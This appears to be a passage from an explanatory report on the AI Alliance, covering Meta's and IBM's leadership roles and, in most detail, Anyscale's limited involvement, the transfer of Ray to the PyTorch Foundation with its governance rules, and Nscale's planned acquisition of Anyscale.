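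Meta's place in the leadership has also changed. According to the June 2025 announcement, an unnamed Meta representative would co-chair both boards with Anthony Annunziata of IBM. An older version of the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's representative on each board as "To be announced". The newer page has no Meta seats and lists Annunziata as sole chairman of the charitable body. LeCun is on that board, but he has left Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. For the trade association, the page lists only Annunziata, although the original plan also gave seats to Aitomatic and ServiceNow.

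Most likely, Meta never publicly filled its seats, and then gave them up or lost them. This is an inference from two versions of a web page, and it does not mean Meta has left, since the Association still lists it as a member. IBM's role is clearer. It employs the chairman, as well as Wampler, who heads the Alliance's technology work, and Agata Ferretti, who leads the Alliance in Europe. This gives the coalition continuity, but also makes it look more like an IBM programme than its long membership list suggests.

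AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026) reported that both founders, Meta and IBM, were among the first two dozen signatories of the July 2026 open letter defending open weights. Meta can sign the letter and still sell a closed model, because the letter defends the freedom to release weights without requiring anyone to do so. Even so, Meta gives up less by supporting open weights now than it did when its leading models were open.

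AI Central argues that Meta's move did little harm to open AI because five other major developers (Google, Alibaba, OpenAI, Mistral and Zhipu) were releasing competitive open-weight models. None of these developers was a founding member of the Alliance.

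## How did Anyscale take part?

Anyscale's documented part in the AI Alliance is small. The company joined as a founding member and gave a statement of support at the launch in December 2023. Its executive chairman, Ion Stoica, promoted the coalition alongside IBM three months later. Anyscale did not commit to a particular project on either occasion. Its largest contribution to open AI since then, the transfer of Ray to the PyTorch Foundation, took place outside the Alliance. Anyscale has also agreed to be acquired by Nscale, a cloud company with capacity to sell in its own data centres.

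### What Anyscale said at the launch

The headline of the AI Alliance's launch announcement lists IBM, Meta and 31 other organisations, including Anyscale. Three other AI start-ups, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Together AI, appear only in the full list. The headline is in alphabetical order, however, and doesn't show how much each member meant to contribute.

In the text, the members describe themselves as, among other things, "champions" of software frameworks, and they list Ray as one of seven examples, along with PyTorch and Kubernetes. This credits them with supporting software that already existed, so Anyscale did not have to improve Ray or release anything new to make it true. "Champion" is also a loose word, and the University of California, Berkeley, a founding member where Ray began, could have claimed to champion it too.

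In his statement, Robert Nishihara, then Anyscale's chief executive, acknowledged AI's benefits and risks and said that if open-source communities are to flourish, "it's imperative that we advance AI ethics, governance and safety". He treated safety as something open source needs in order to thrive, whereas Darío Gil of IBM argued at the time that openness makes AI safer.

Nishihara did not explain why. He may have been thinking of politics, since a serious accident involving an open model could lead governments to restrict open release, including by developers who had nothing to do with it. Or he may have been thinking of customers, because a bank or a hospital is unlikely to build on open software it does not trust. Either reason would lead a company like Anyscale to support safety work it does not do itself, but both are inferences. He did not mention Ray or any specific project, funding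 or staff.

Some members were more specific. David Kanter of MLCommons looked forward to working with the Alliance on performance and safety benchmarks, which his organisation already produced. Orran Krieger of the Mass Open Cloud Alliance offered its cloud for members to try out new tools on an existing community of researchers. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation offered a "neutral home" for essential parts of the AI ecosystem, and mentioned the PyTorch Foundation as one of the bodies involved. Anyscale could have made a similar offer, such as providing engineers to help members run large safety tests on Ray.

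Still, Nishihara's statement was no vaguer than many others. Jeff Boudreau of Dell, for example, said only that the Alliance was "a positive step". A member could also make a vague statement and later contribute. Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic said only that his company and its partners were eager to contribute and benefit, but Aitomatic later led the work on SemiKong, the Alliance's model for the chip industry, and Nguyen became chief architect of Project Tapestry.

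### Signs of later activity

The clearest sign that Anyscale stayed involved after the launch is an interview at the South by Southwest festival in March 2024. Just after Gil and Stoica appeared on a panel about open and closed AI, the analyst Patrick Moorhead questioned them about the Alliance for The Six Five's *Why the Future of AI Should be Open* (2024). The programme's introduction credits both IBM and Anyscale with "pivotal roles" in the coalition.

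The conversation supports this only for IBM. Gil said that members had filled in a survey about their interests, the Alliance had formed working groups from the answers, and technical results would start to appear in about a month. When Moorhead asked about Anyscale and its interest in the Alliance, Stoica said he wore "multiple hats", at Anyscale, Databricks and Berkeley, and then talked about open source in general. Gil had already presented him as representing Berkeley.

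Stoica mainly argued that open models and infrastructure let everyone work on the same problems, while companies that build closed models work in isolation and ideas pass between them mostly when employees change jobs. He also worried that universities were being left out. His colleagues at Berkeley had developed Spark themselves, but training a large model takes more data and computing power than a university has. He hoped the Alliance would bring academics back into the process. His concern for universities is a good reason for a professor to support the Alliance, but it explains less about why a software company would.

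Stoica also set a higher standard for openness than the Alliance had. He wanted fully open models, which anyone could examine for problems. A country or an industry could then train its own version without data it considered unsafe. Meta's Llama 2 falls short because Meta did not release its training data. Anyscale's business does not depend on models being this open. Stoica pointed out that Ray had helped train ChatGPT, a closed product.

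The AI Alliance describes its members as organisations that commit resources and provide "thought leadership". Stoica's appearance is a fair example of thought leadership, since it was public support from a senior figure at Anyscale. It is not evidence that the company supplied engineers or code.

Anyscale does not hold a leading position in the Alliance. The AI Alliance's leadership page lists nobody from the company on either board or on the staff. The company also had no seat on the trade association's first board, which the AI Alliance announced in June 2025. Companies without a board seat can still do useful work on the steering committee or in the working groups. An Anyscale engineer could have contributed to a group as large as the one on safety evaluation without attracting public notice. It is unclear whether Anyscale is still a member.

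Dean Wampler, the Alliance's head of technology, worked on scalable machine learning with Ray at Anyscale, according to O'Reilly's *Dean Wampler*. His MLconf biography places that job before his move to IBM, which he now represents in the Alliance. His Alliance profile mentions his roots in the Ray community but not his time at Anyscale. The Alliance therefore has a technical leader who knows Ray well, but his work there is IBM's contribution, not Anyscale's.

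Any Alliance team can use Ray, which Anyscale developed, under its open-source licence without asking the company. A university could use Ray to clean a dataset for the Alliance's data catalogue, for example, without Anyscale taking part in the project. Anyscale would be taking part if its engineers helped to design the work or fixed a fault in Ray to make it possible.

### What Anyscale stood to gain

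Nishihara gave a public-spirited reason for supporting the Alliance, but Anyscale also had a commercial interest in open models. In March 2023 he told SiliconANGLE (*The rise of AI*, 2023) that succeeding with AI typically means running it across thousands of machines, which Ray makes easier. If 1,000 companies use a closed model through its developer's online service, only the developer and its cloud providers have to run it at scale. If the same companies download an open model, each must find a way to run it and becomes a possible Anyscale customer. Many would need only a single machine or would pay another firm to host the model, so far fewer than 1,000 would be likely customers.

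Anyscale's current chief executive, Keerti Melkote, came close to making this argument when the company announced its sale in July 2026. He said in Nscale's (2026) announcement that companies are moving from using AI to "building their own", and that the combined business would help more of them do so. Nscale expects customers to use the combined business to adapt models to their own data and run AI agents in-house with open-source models.

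These statements are about 2026 and do not prove why Anyscale joined the Alliance in 2023. Still, it is reasonable to infer that commercial interest played a part, since membership cost little and associated Ray with the best-known open models. Anyscale had less reason to campaign against closed developers, which also need to coordinate large numbers of machines. Nishihara and colleagues list xAI among the companies presenting their use of Ray in 2025. This may help explain why Nishihara's launch statement contained none of Gil's criticism of a few companies with a closed vision.

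### Handing over Ray

In October 2025, Anyscale transferred Ray to the PyTorch Foundation. By then, users had downloaded Ray more than 237 million times, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). Ray's founders said they made the move because they were building a worldwide community of contributors. They expected every layer of AI infrastructure to settle on an open-source standard and wanted Ray to be the one for distributed computing. The transfer also serves Anyscale's business, because Google or Microsoft will more readily invest in a framework that a smaller competitor doesn't own.

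The transfer changed Ray's ownership more than its day-to-day control. Projects hosted by the PyTorch Foundation transfer their assets to the Linux Foundation and adopt open governance, but their maintainers continue to oversee them. Nishihara told contributors in *Ray joining PyTorch Foundation* that he did not expect day-to-day development to change, and he promised a technical charter.

Under Ray's *Governance*, anyone can propose a change to the code, but one of the project's committers must approve it. A technical steering committee sets the overall direction, and a few lead maintainers make any remaining decisions. As of June 2026, the steering committee had six members. Three of them, Anyscale's founders Nishihara, Stoica and Philipp Moritz, were also the lead maintainers.

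Appointing a new committer requires votes from more than 67% of the six-member steering committee. Four votes come to only 66.7%, so a candidate needs five. The three founders cannot appoint anyone without support from two other members, but any two founders can block an appointment.

The transfer still matters because a neutral body now holds the project's assets and will keep them if Anyscale changes hands or goes out of business. Users already had the right to copy and change Ray's code, but the transfer makes investing in Ray safer for outside companies than when Anyscale owned it, even though Anyscale's founders still have most of the authority over its development.

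Several Alliance members were involved in this. The Linux Foundation, which had offered the Alliance a neutral home for shared software, now provides one for Ray. Joe Spisak, a Meta manager on the PyTorch Foundation's board, welcomed the move, and Anyscale names Red Hat among the companies whose engineers have improved Ray over the past year. But neither Anyscale nor the Linux Foundation presented the transfer as Alliance work, so it is better evidence of Anyscale's commitment to open software than to the Alliance.

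### Other coalitions in 2026

In July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition for open AI security tools. Anyscale is listed among its inaugural partners, but the list grew after the launch, so Anyscale may have joined later. Anyscale has good reason to work with both Nvidia and the rival chip makers in the AI Alliance, since its customers rent Nvidia chips but may want to use others.

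As of 3 August, however, Anyscale's name was missing from the July open letter defending open weights. Anyscale did not necessarily refuse to sign. Its managers may not have been invited, may have disagreed with the wording, or may have been busy with the sale of the company, which they announced six days after the letter came out.

### The sale to Nscale

On 30 July 2026, Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out computing power, agreed to buy Anyscale. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that the price was about $1.65 billion. That would be about 11% of the $14.6 billion at which investors had valued Nscale in March.

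Nscale (2026) had announced that valuation together with three new directors, including Nick Clegg, who had spoken for Meta at the AI Alliance's launch. There is no evidence that this connection influenced the sale.

Anyscale is to keep its brand, and its roughly 200 employees are to join Nscale. Customers will still be able to choose where they run their work, and Anyscale has promised that its platform will keep running on all major clouds after the sale. Ray will stay under the PyTorch Foundation, which Nscale plans to join as a platinum member. Anyscale has also promised to invest more in Ray and to try to expand its governance.

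The companies argue that they can improve software and hardware faster by designing them together. For example, two tasks that constantly exchange data should run on machines with a fast connection between them, and a scheduler can arrange this only if it knows how the data centre is wired. BTW Media finds the technical argument credible but unproven. Cloud providers already share such information, open-source contributors can use it without belonging to a hardware company, and neither Nscale nor Anyscale has published a test showing a gain from common ownership.

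BTW Media also doubts that Anyscale's platform will remain neutral. Nscale earns nothing from idle chips, so it has a reason to steer Anyscale's customers towards its own data centres. It could do this without breaking any promise. For example, the platform might still work on Amazon's cloud but get new features months later than on Nscale's machines, or the same job might cost more there. The companies have not disclosed any commitment to offer equal features on every cloud.

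This is a serious weakness, and Nscale's finances make it worse. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company owed $5.5 billion at the end of September, up from $78.9 million nine months earlier. For those nine months, Nscale expected to report revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion, and it warned investors that it would need more capital. This financial pressure will make it harder for Nscale to treat rival clouds evenly. Nscale's income also does not depend on open AI succeeding, because its largest customer is Anthropic, which sells closed models.

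Ray is better protected than Anyscale's paid platform because Nscale is buying the company, not the open-source project. If Nscale neglected other companies' hardware, those companies could contribute the missing support themselves or, as a last resort, develop their own version of the code. But Nscale would employ many of the people who know Ray best, including all three lead maintainers if the founders stay. BTW Media warns that Nscale could direct their attention to its own needs without closing any code. Anyscale could keep its promise about governance most convincingly by appointing more people from other companies to Ray's steering committee.

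The companies expected to complete the sale in the second half of 2026, subject to regulatory approval. By mid-November, there was no public report that they had done so.
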